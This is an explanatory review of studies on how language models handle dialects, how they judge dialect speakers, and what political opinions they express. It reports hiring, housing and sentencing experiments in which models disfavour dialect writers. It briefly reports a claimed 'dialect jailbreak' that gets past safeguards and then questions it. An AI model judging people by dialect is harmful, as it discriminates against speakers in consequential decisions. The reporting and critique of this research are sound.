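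### Dialects of other languages

Arabic speakers read and write Modern Standard Arabic but mostly speak regional dialects. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested 19 open models on about 3,000 exam questions translated by hand into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic, and their performance varied substantially by dialect. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), most models chose the right answer more often when a dialogue was in Standard Arabic, but the gap was "not drastic". *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compared a prestigious dialect with a less prestigious one and often found only a small difference. Accuracy peaked at around 66%, so many of the wrong answers probably had more to do with the difficulty of the questions than with dialect.

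Models do much worse on tasks that depend on a dialect's own vocabulary. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tests open models on the German dialect of Mainz. They gave the correct meaning of dialect words 4.2% of the time on average, and the best model scored 6.3%. A reader can often follow an exam question in dialect from the words it shares with the standard language, but a dialect word on its own has no familiar words around it.

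Many dialects go untested. According to *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), the large multilingual test suites that developers commonly use include neither Bavarian nor South Tyrolean, so a developer who relies on them would not notice if a model handled these dialects poorly.

### Should a model reply in dialect?

A model can understand a dialect without replying in it. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on about 50 everyday messages in each of ten varieties of English. The model's replies kept 78% of the distinctive features of messages in Standard American English, 16% of those in Indian English and 3% of those in African American English. The figure for Standard American English is high partly because most of the features counted were ordinary grammar that any fluent reply would contain.

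Native speakers then rated replies to the other eight varieties as 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending on average than replies to standard American and British English, and rated the models' understanding of the message 9% worse. Telling GPT-3.5 to imitate the writer's style made its replies more stereotyped. GPT-4's imitations showed better understanding but were even more stereotyped. One Singaporean found the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply "slightly cringeworthy", while some Nigerian speakers enjoyed the replies they saw.

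Newer models still tend to reply in standard English. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, used recorded interviews with speakers of African American English (AAE). Gemini 2.5 Flash detected five features of AAE grammar well when it reasoned first, with an F1 score of 0.91 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). When Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini wrote the next turn in a conversation, 5 to 7.5% of their turns contained any of the five features, compared with 14% of the turns people had spoken. Gemini used AAE least when it reasoned first, although that was also when it detected the dialect best.

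Dialect speakers don't necessarily want more dialect in a model's replies. According to De Timmerman and colleagues, speakers of African American English (AAE) in Finch and colleagues' *Finding A Voice* (2025) rated chatbots lower the more AAE features the replies contained. Mire and colleagues report that the speakers in that study also trusted an AAE chatbot less than one that used standard English. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American participants often thought that text from some models sounded more heavily AAE than transcripts of real AAE speech. That study recommends letting Black Americans choose when a model switches to AAE.

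De Timmerman and colleagues object that making people ask for their own dialect burdens those whom models already serve worse. They would prefer models to adapt to the conversation unprompted. But a model that switches automatically has to guess the user's dialect, and a wrong or exaggerated guess can be insulting. A setting that the user chooses once would remove most of the burden without the guesswork, though speakers should not need a setting to be understood.

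### Attempts to close the gap

A user or developer can ask a model to rephrase a question in Standard English before answering it. Lin and colleagues found that this generally improved scores in both AAE and Standard English, but models still did worse on AAE questions with rephrasing than on Standard English questions without it. Rephrasing also made the answers longer and so more expensive. It may work better for other tasks. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) cites work in which converting dialect sentences into standard Vietnamese improved translation and the detection of positive or negative feeling.

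Developers can also train models on more dialect text. In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) divide a model's score on dialect by its score on standard Japanese. They report that training on dialect data improved this ratio for models that take spoken input.

In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English and then on ordinary examples of instructions and answers. The table shows the models' scores on language tests in standard English and on the same tests after software converted them into AAE.

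| Model | Standard, before | AAE, before | Standard, after | AAE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 68.4 | 56.1 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 52.9 | 43.2 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 62.8 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 43.7 |

The gap between standard English and AAE shrank in all three models, but only Qwen became much better at AAE. Llama's gap narrowed mainly because it got worse at standard English, and Gemma got worse at both.

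Painter and colleagues also trained the models to write in Australian, Indian and Northern British English. One method rewarded them for using as many dialect features as possible, as counted by a classifier. It produced the highest counts, but when people compared Llama's replies from three training methods, they never gave this one the most votes for sounding like the dialect. Some of the models' attempts at Indian English read like caricature, such as "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". A developer who wants natural dialect will probably need speakers of it to judge the results, because a program that counts features can reward exaggeration.

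## How models judge the speakers of a dialect

A language model that sorts job applications can detect an applicant's dialect from their writing and rank them lower because of it, even when the prompt names neither the dialect nor the group that speaks it. Researchers call this bias covert, and they call bias overt when it appears in response to a group or dialect that the prompt names.

### The experiment with human listeners

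The test for covert bias comes from research on how people react to speech. In the matched guise technique, which dates from 1960, listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate each speaker's character. Often one person records the same passage in both, without the listeners knowing. If they then rate the speaker as less intelligent in one version, the cause is the language or dialect, since the speaker and the meaning are the same.

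Researchers have run such experiments with African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). Listeners can tell from speech alone that someone is Black more often than by chance, and they attach racial stereotypes to the voice. In a 2022 experiment by King and colleagues, listeners thought a Black speaker giving an alibi was more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE than when it was in SAE.

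These judgements affect people's access to housing. *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes* describes tests in which white and minority callers phoned landlords to ask about viewing a property. The landlords turned the minority callers away far more often.

### Matched guise probing

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) adapted the technique to language models. It replaced the recordings with 2,019 AAE tweets, each paired with an SAE version that has the same meaning. In one pair, about bad dreams, the AAE phrase "they be feelin too real" becomes "they feel too real" in SAE.

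They put each tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The score for an adjective x is the average log ratio of its two probabilities:

q(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ ln [ p(x | AAE textᵢ) / p(x | SAE textᵢ) ],

where n is the number of pairs. Suppose that a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.0012 after an AAE tweet and 0.0008 after the SAE version. The ratio is 1.5, and its natural logarithm is about 0.41. If a second pair gives 0.0005 and 0.0010, the logarithm is about −0.69, and the average over the two pairs is −0.14. A positive score means that the model associates the word more with AAE, and a negative score means that it associates the word more with SAE.

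Because the score is a ratio, it does not depend on how common the word is. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 would also give 0.41. This lets researchers compare rare adjectives with common ones, but a word the model would almost never produce can still have a high score.

### Stereotypes, jobs and verdicts in 2024

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now old. They took adjectives from a series of studies, published between 1933 and 2012, in which Americans picked the five words that best described an ethnic group. To measure overt bias, they gave the models prompts that named Black and white people. The table shows the five strongest associations in each case.

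| Source | Associations |
|---|---|
| People asked about African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People asked about African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, AAE text | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

GPT-4's associations were all flattering when the prompt named the race and all unflattering when it contained the dialect. In the other four model families, the covert associations matched the 1933 list best and the 2012 list worst. Hofmann and colleagues left GPT-4 out of this comparison because it required ranking every adjective, and OpenAI did not give access to all the probabilities.

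They also conclude that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people, but the methods differ, so the comparison is inexact. People in the earlier studies answered a direct question about a named group and could choose any words they thought typical. The models' lists contain the words whose probability rises most from SAE to AAE, which excludes pleasant words that are equally likely after both texts. A fairer comparison would give people the same tweets and ask them to rate the writers.

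Hofmann and colleagues scored 84 occupations in the same way. The average score was −0.046, so a typical occupation was about 4.5% less likely after an AAE text. The occupations least associated with AAE included psychologist, professor and economist, and those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard. More prestigious occupations generally had lower scores, but this link was not statistically significant in GPT-3.5, the newest model in that analysis.

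Hofmann and colleagues then had the models judge hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. When the charge was an unspecified crime, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases with AAE tweets and 62.1% with SAE tweets. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder and offered a choice between life and death, the models chose death in 27.7% of AAE cases and 22.8% of SAE cases. The tweets were unrelated to any crime, so the experiment shows that dialect alone can change a model's verdict. No court would work this way, and Hofmann and colleagues oppose using models for such decisions.

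### Larger models and human feedback

Larger models predicted African American English text better than smaller ones and showed less overt prejudice, but they showed more covert prejudice.

To examine preference tuning, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. They rated the five strongest associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The rating for overt associations rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, while the rating for covert associations went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap between overt and covert bias was therefore wider in the model trained on human feedback. The two models may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only a rough test of feedback.

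Hofmann and colleagues think this happened because people recognise and remove open racism when they filter training text and rate answers. Few people notice a judgement that depends on dialect. Hofmann said in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* that companies had apparently not been testing for it. Resnik warned about this pattern.

### Dialect, topic and register

AAE tweets and SAE tweets tend to be about different things, so a model might respond to the topic instead of the dialect. The paired tweets avoid this problem, but Hofmann and colleagues also used unpaired ones, arguing that topic and dialect go together in real life. Their main figures average the two sets. Some of the 6.6-point gap in convictions could therefore come from topic, although the results for paired and unpaired tweets were broadly consistent.

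Paired texts can still differ in register (how formal they are) as well as dialect. The AAE tweets were spontaneous, while paid online workers wrote the SAE versions. A worker who changes "cus" to "because" removes an informal spelling that people use in many dialects. The tweets may also have more distinctive AAE features than is typical, because the researchers who assembled them kept only those that a dialect classifier labelled as AAE with 99.9% confidence. Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier on web pages, but it probably works better on tweets.

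Hofmann and colleagues answer part of this objection well. They tested eight features of AAE separately, including "finna" (about to), "ain't" and the "-in" ending of words like "buildin". Each feature on its own strengthened the stereotyped associations, and the effect was stronger in texts with more features. They also found that the effect was not a general reaction to dialects or to departures from SAE. Some of these features are also informal, but the habitual "be" is a grammatical feature that few people use unless they speak AAE.

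In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) used 350 Wikipedia articles rather than tweets. The articles were in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German, and the researchers made standard German versions that a native speaker checked. Encyclopedia articles are fairly formal in either version. The size of the bias hardly varied with the article's topic.

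The researchers also checked whether models simply treat dialect as bad spelling. They damaged standard German texts by changing each word with 50% probability, either by altering a letter or by removing, replacing or adding a word. On every trait except friendliness, all the models showed more bias against dialect than against the damaged text, although not every difference was statistically significant. This pattern would be hard to explain by errors alone.

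### Bias against German dialects

Bui and colleagues tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, on six traits that Germans commonly associate with dialect speakers. The only positive trait is being friendly. The others are being careless, closed-minded, rural, temperamental and uneducated.

In the association task, a model saw one text in dialect and one in standard German and assigned each of ten adjectives to one of the writers. The score is

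bias = (share of the dialect writer's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's words that fit the opposite) − 1.

If four of the five words a model assigns to the dialect writer mean "uneducated" and four of the five it assigns to the standard writer mean "educated", the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means every word matched the stereotype. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 on education.

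In the decision task, the model wrote short profiles of the two writers and then chose between them. For example, it decided which writer should visit a job stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers. Each choice scored +1 if it followed the stereotype and −1 if it went against it. GPT-5 Mini averaged 0.91 on education, so it followed the stereotype in more than 95% of those choices.

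These scores look far larger than the effects in the 2024 study, but the tests force a choice, so a model with only a slight preference for one writer could pick that writer every time and score 1. Some traits are also more unfair to assign than others. German dialects are more common outside cities, so a model that guesses that a Bavarian writer lives in the countryside may often be right, but the dialect gives it no similar reason to guess that the writer is careless.

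Bias also increased with model size in Bui and colleagues' study of decisions about dialect texts. When they compared smaller and larger models from the same family, the larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons that showed a significant difference. They suggest this is because larger models have learned more about the world, including what people think of dialects.

### Judging two writers side by side

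*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rate dialects differently when they can compare them, as an employer compares applicants for a shortlist. The study used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness, sometimes seeing it alone and sometimes alongside the other version.

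They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the average difference between paired scores by the standard deviation of those differences. If SAE tweets score 0.6 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, d is 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

When the models rated tweets separately, they gave tweets in Standard American English better scores on nearly every trait. The effect size (d) was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models for articulateness, and below 0.2 for determination. When the models rated both versions of a tweet together, most of the gaps grew. DeepSeek-V3's d values increased by 52% on average.

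A second measure, the counterfactual fairness gap, is the average size of the difference between paired scores, regardless of direction. When the models rated tweets separately, Llama had the largest gaps, even though most of its d values were small. It must often have scored two versions of a tweet differently without always favouring the SAE one. Some of the gap is probably noise, since a model that rated tweets at random would also have a large gap.

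The side-by-side test may overstate how much dialect would affect a real shortlist. The two tweets mean the same thing, so they differ almost only in style, whereas real applicants also differ in experience and qualifications. The prompts also asked about the tweet, not its writer. When the models rated tweets separately, the largest differences were in articulateness, incoherence and lack of sophistication, the traits closest to writing style. A low score for sophistication might reflect a tweet's informality as much as prejudice about its writer.

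An employer could easily score each application separately instead of showing a model several at once, which should reduce the influence of dialect but would not remove it.

### Naming a race and naming a dialect

Hofmann and colleagues found that models judged speakers much more favourably when a prompt named the group than when it showed text in the group's dialect. Bui and colleagues, by contrast, found that describing someone as a writer of "Alemannic German dialect" usually produced more bias than showing the model a text in Alemannic. In the decision task, naming the dialect had the stronger effect in 88% of the comparisons where the two methods differed significantly.

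Kondapally and colleagues also report that overt bias is stronger than covert bias, which they say contradicts the 2024 result, but their evidence is mixed. Labelling the tweets as SAE and AAE increased the differences for DeepSeek-V3 and the small GPT-4 model when the two tweets appeared together, but made DeepSeek-V3 and Llama less biased when tweets appeared one at a time.

A difference in labels explains most of the contradiction. Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while the two later studies named a dialect. Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting Black people, but they have probably paid much less attention to the phrase "dialect speaker". Kondapally and colleagues also included the tweet along with the label, so the model had both cues at once. The label did not help, even though it told the model that the unfamiliar grammar was a dialect and not a set of mistakes.

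Naming a user's race can still make a model avoid a task. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user said "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same with "White" or "Singaporean". In others, the instruction imitated African American English (AAE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Google's Gemma 3 often avoided the task, usually by asking for the full prompt. It avoided the task 630 times in about 2,200 attempts when the user said he was Black, and 116 times when the instruction was in AAE.

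Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets users past a model's safeguards. But in their control condition, a plain SAE instruction with no statement about the user, Gemma avoided the task 95 times, slightly less often than with AAE. This suggests that the statement about race caused most of the evasions, and that AAE prompts had fewer because they left it out, not because of the dialect. The Singlish result, with only 16 evasions, supports the jailbreak explanation better. However, the study used one invented instruction per dialect, and the AAE one included the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil'", which seems unlikely to come from a real user.

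### Race, prestige and accent

A model that judges AAE speakers less favourably might be responding to race, since most of them are Black, or to the dialect's low prestige. Comparing AAE with SAE cannot separate the two explanations, because the dialects differ in both respects.

Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University designed an experiment to separate the effect of a speaker's race from that of a dialect's prestige. According to Dal News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in Standard American English, African American English (AAE), Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Most speakers of both Nigerian varieties are Black, but the standard variety has more prestige than Pidgin. A model that responds only to race should therefore mark down both, while one that responds only to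 prestige should mark down Pidgin and AAE much more than Nigerian Standard English.

The researchers put the sentences to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and collected more than half a million scores. In housing scenarios, the models described each writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and the researchers measured the probabilities of words such as "reliable" and "shady". The three roles let them check whether bias changes as the relationship gets closer. Dal News reports that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

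Abdullah argued in an interview with Smith (2026, *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*) that any difference between the versions had to come from the dialect. That is true, but a dialect can affect a model in more than one way. Nigerian Pidgin differs from SAE far more than AAE does, and a model that misinterprets part of a sentence may describe its writer differently for that reason. Models also give worse answers to questions in some dialects, which makes this explanation plausible.

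Models can also judge educated Nigerian English unfavourably. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba gave GPT-4 four news texts, each in a standard and a Nigerian version. GPT-4 rated the Nigerian versions as less professional and described local features as "errors". Nigeria's national news media use this variety, so low prestige within Nigeria cannot explain the ratings. Four texts are too few to show how common the problem is, and GPT-4 is an old model.

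Models that process speech can judge speakers by their accent as well as their grammar and vocabulary. *The Cost of Sounding Different*, a University of Washington study reported by Schlosser (2026) in *Accent bias*, had speech models from Google and OpenAI score speakers in interviews and tests. The models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script.

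The models had transcribed the accented speech accurately, so mishearing is unlikely to explain the lower scores. This design is close to the original matched guise experiment and avoids the problems with tweets, because the words are identical across accents. An accent might reasonably affect the score in a pronunciation test, but it should not affect how an interviewer rates the content of an answer.

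### From associations to decisions

Abdullah told Smith that covert bias lies in the probabilities a model gives to words rather than in the text it produces, so ordinary testing will miss it. Measuring those probabilities makes the method sensitive, but it is unclear whether the bias affects anyone, since a model that gives "lazy" a probability of 0.0012 instead of 0.0008 will hardly ever call anyone lazy.

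The evidence that associations predict decisions is mixed. Bui and colleagues found that models' associations and decisions usually followed the same stereotypes, except on friendliness. Most of the significant results in the association task linked dialect writers with unfriendly words, but in the decision task the same models treated them as friendlier than writers of standard German, as Germans generally do. In 2024, GPT-3.5 also had very negative associations with AAE but linked it only weakly to less prestigious jobs.

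Experiments differ from real decisions, in which a hiring system would normally see an applicant's qualifications and a person might review its recommendation. Dialect probably has the most influence when a model has no other information about the speaker, as in the trials based on a tweet. It could still determine which of two similar applicants is chosen. A small disadvantage also matters more when one model screens thousands of people than when one landlord screens callers.

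Kalluri told Stanford HAI that policymakers should consider banning language models from academic assessment, hiring and legal decisions. The experiments do not show how often real systems discriminate, so they only partly support a ban, but they are a good reason to test models. Orji told Smith that organisations should test a model on the dialects its users speak before deploying it. An employer could give the model the same application in two dialects and compare the results.

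### The newest models

None of these studies of written dialect tested the most capable commercial models of late 2026. Most used open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, which are convenient because researchers can run them and read their output probabilities. Companies often restrict access to these probabilities, so Hofmann and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 out of several analyses.

The closest evidence on the newest models comes from GPT-5 Mini, which showed some of the strongest biases in the German study, and from the Google and OpenAI speech models. Both results suggest that dialect prejudice did not end with GPT-4. Larger models tend to be more prejudiced, so the newest ones might be worse still, but developers have also changed how they train them. Letting a model reason before it answers can narrow the gap in accuracy between dialects, but it is not known whether this also makes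 the model fairer to the people who write in those dialects.

Tests that use ratings or choices, like those Kondapally and Bui used, require only a model's answers, not its probabilities. Anyone who can use a commercial model could therefore repeat the tests on it.

### Counterfactual fairness tuning

"We don't have a solution yet," Sharese King, a co-author of the 2024 study, said in UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. Kondapally and colleagues have since tried counterfactual fairness tuning, in which developers train a model to give the same score to two texts that differ only in something it should ignore.

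The researchers first recorded the scores that Llama 3.1 8B gave to Standard American English (SAE) tweets on their own. They then trained the model to give those scores to both the SAE and the African American English (AAE) version of each tweet. If it had rated an SAE tweet 4 for intelligence and the AAE version 3, the target for both became 4. They chose the SAE scores because the original model rated those tweets less negatively, and they acknowledge that this makes SAE the reference point.

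The training only partly worked. When the model rated tweets separately, the effect size fell for about half of the 12 traits and rose for others. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. It lists intelligence and articulateness among the successes but elsewhere reports that the gaps for both grew. When the model rated the two versions together, the gaps narrowed for determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression but widened for the other eight traits.

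Kondapally and colleagues also tried telling the models to be fair to both dialects. This reduced bias in the side-by-side ratings and, for several traits, in the separate ratings. It sometimes worked better than the training, but the results depended on the wording of the instruction and varied between runs.

The mixed result may be due as much to the training as to the problem itself. The training taught the model to match separate ratings, so it had no direct practice at comparing two writers. Including side-by-side examples might help. Kondapally and colleagues also warn that matching the scores could leave the source of the bias untouched, so a model might learn to rate tweets equally and still recommend the SAE writer for the better job. They did not test the tuned model on such decisions.

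## Whose opinions models express

A chatbot's answer about gun control or immigration can favour one side even if every fact in it is correct. To find out whose opinions such answers resemble, researchers often ask a model opinion poll questions and compare its answers with people's.

### Giving a model an opinion poll

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They labelled the answer options with letters and recorded the probability a model gave each letter as its next word. They excluded the option to refuse, ignored any other next words, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This gave each model a distribution of answers, which they could compare with the answers of all Americans or of 60 groups, such as Democrats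 or people over 65.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance (WD), which is the least work needed to turn one spread into the other when moving all the answers by one option costs 1. For a question with N ordered options, the score is

score = 1 − WD / (N − 1),

averaged over the questions. A score of 1 means that the spreads are identical.

Suppose that people split 10/40/40/10 over "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", and that a model always picks "agree". To match the model, 10% of the people would have to move one step, 40% one step and another 10% two steps, so the distance is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7. The score is 1 − 0.7/3, or about 0.77. That looks like a fairly good match, although half the population disagrees and the model never does. A model that chose each option 25% of the time would score 0.9.

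In the 2023 results, ada, the smaller of OpenAI's two untuned models in the study, scored highest with every ideological group, from very conservative to very liberal. A model could get such scores by spreading its probability widely across the answers because it is too weak to distinguish between them.

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete. Each of the 60 groups was closer to national opinion than any model was. The untuned models came closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics, while OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, so it exaggerated liberal views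 and missed the variation among liberals. On religion, however, it matched conservatives best. All the models represented people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, made a worldwide version at Anthropic. GlobalOpinionQA has 2,556 questions from two cross-national surveys. It measures similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance:

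similarity = 1 − √[½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)],

where P is the model's spread, Q is a country's, M is the average of the two, and KL is the divergence that also serves as the penalty in preference tuning. With base-2 logarithms, the model that always picks "agree" scores only 0.37, so this measure is harder on a model with one view. However, it ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answered "a great deal", a model that always said "a fair amount" and one that always said "not at all" would both score 0. With four options, OpinionQA's formula would give them 0.67 and 0.

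The one Anthropic model in the study gave answers most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America, but it often favoured one answer more strongly than people in any of those places did. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Translating the questions into Russian did not bring its answers closer to those of Russians. Asking it how a Russian would answer did, but the shift was too large. The probability it gave to calling sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, while about 31% of Russians gave that answer.

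### What happens when a model has to choose

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how this format affects the results, using the Political Compass Test. This popular online quiz has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and no neutral option. It places people on two scales, from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. Of 12 earlier studies that had given the quiz to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model choose an option.

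Without such a prompt, five of the ten models in the 2024 study gave at most one usable answer each. Most of the unusable answers were reasonable, and 63% of those the researchers read argued both sides. The researchers then pressed the models to choose an option, at the extreme by warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still hardly ever chose one, while one version of Mistral always did.

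Small changes in wording also affected the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, moved its score from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), which is further left and more libertarian. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's chart for the 2020 election.

When the researchers asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Röttger and colleagues describe the overall change as a move toward the libertarian right. But neither model switched the other way on any statement, so the models might just tend to disagree more in such pieces. That would look like a move to the right if most of the affected economic statements were left-wing.

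Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in questions about culture and values. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the answers of five leading models by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between countries. A change of format could therefore affect answers more than a person's nationality does. They also retested a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. The original test made the model choose, but when Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o picked it every time.

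These results are a good reason to distrust any single coordinate, but they may exaggerate how unstable the models are. Both teams tested wording and format at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most likely answer, so a change in probability from 51% to 49% looks like a complete reversal. A preference that disappears when a neutral option is offered can still matter in a system that has to rank people or choose between them.

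The slant varies less in direction than in size. GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice question. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on a range of political tests. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, format and other settings. Most models leaned libertarian-left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all strongly affected their scores.

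### Slant in the texts people ask for

Röttger and colleagues recommended testing models on tasks that people actually give them and limiting claims to those tasks. Several of them later built IssueBench (2025), which combines about 3,900 templates, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues, both drawn from real conversations with chatbots. Each issue appears in neutral, favourable and unfavourable framings, which makes 2.49 million prompts. The ten models they tested often took a consistent side on an issue, and the models usually took the same side. On issues for which the researchers had polling data, all the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

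*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a Swedish study that used the same idea before the country's 2026 election. Researchers had six models generate roughly 148,000 texts, including opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues. They classified each text as positive, negative or neutral and compared it with the parties' positions. Most models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. These results do not contradict IssueBench, because the middle of Swedish politics differs from the middle of American politics. A model could also end up in the middle by siding with the left on half the issues and the right on the other half.

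Models can show a much stronger party preference when they are forced to choose. Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterms and told them not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%. Even in heavily Republican districts, GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 cases. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which it said does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The result shows which party GPT favours when a user insists on a name, as some voters will. It does not show that GPT's ordinary writing is partisan, and the Swedish texts suggest that much of it isn't.

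Models may express more values strongly in longer conversations than in answers to single questions. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) gave eight models 20 role-play scenarios in which they had to make decisions under competing pressures. At the peak of the role-play, models strongly expressed about 0.75 more values, out of ten, than they did in response to direct political questions. Their answers also became more sensitive to paraphrasing in the later stages, so making a test more realistic does not necessarily make its results more stable.

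All these studies need a way to decide what counts as left or right. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compare a model's predicted votes with parties' actual votes, which places models and parties in the same political space. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, left the decision to readers. More than 10,000 Americans made about 180,000 judgements of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, and readers of both parties saw more slant in OpenAI's models than in Google's. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant.

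Democrats saw the slant too, so Republican hostility to technology companies cannot fully explain that perception. But if the evidence on a question favours one party's position, even an accurate answer will probably look slanted to readers of both parties.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than the company's earlier models. Strongly worded liberal prompts led to more bias than strongly worded conservative ones.

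OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. This figure is low partly because few people ask ChatGPT about politics. If one answer in a thousand were about politics, for example, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones. The share of political answers that are biased is more useful to someone worried about election advice.

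Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) tests models with pairs of opposed requests. A model might have to argue for the Republican approach to healthcare in one prompt and for the Democratic approach in the other. A grading model checks whether it responds equally thoroughly and willingly to both. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would count as bias. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The table shows the share of pairs graded even-handed.

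| Model | Even-handed pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 89 |
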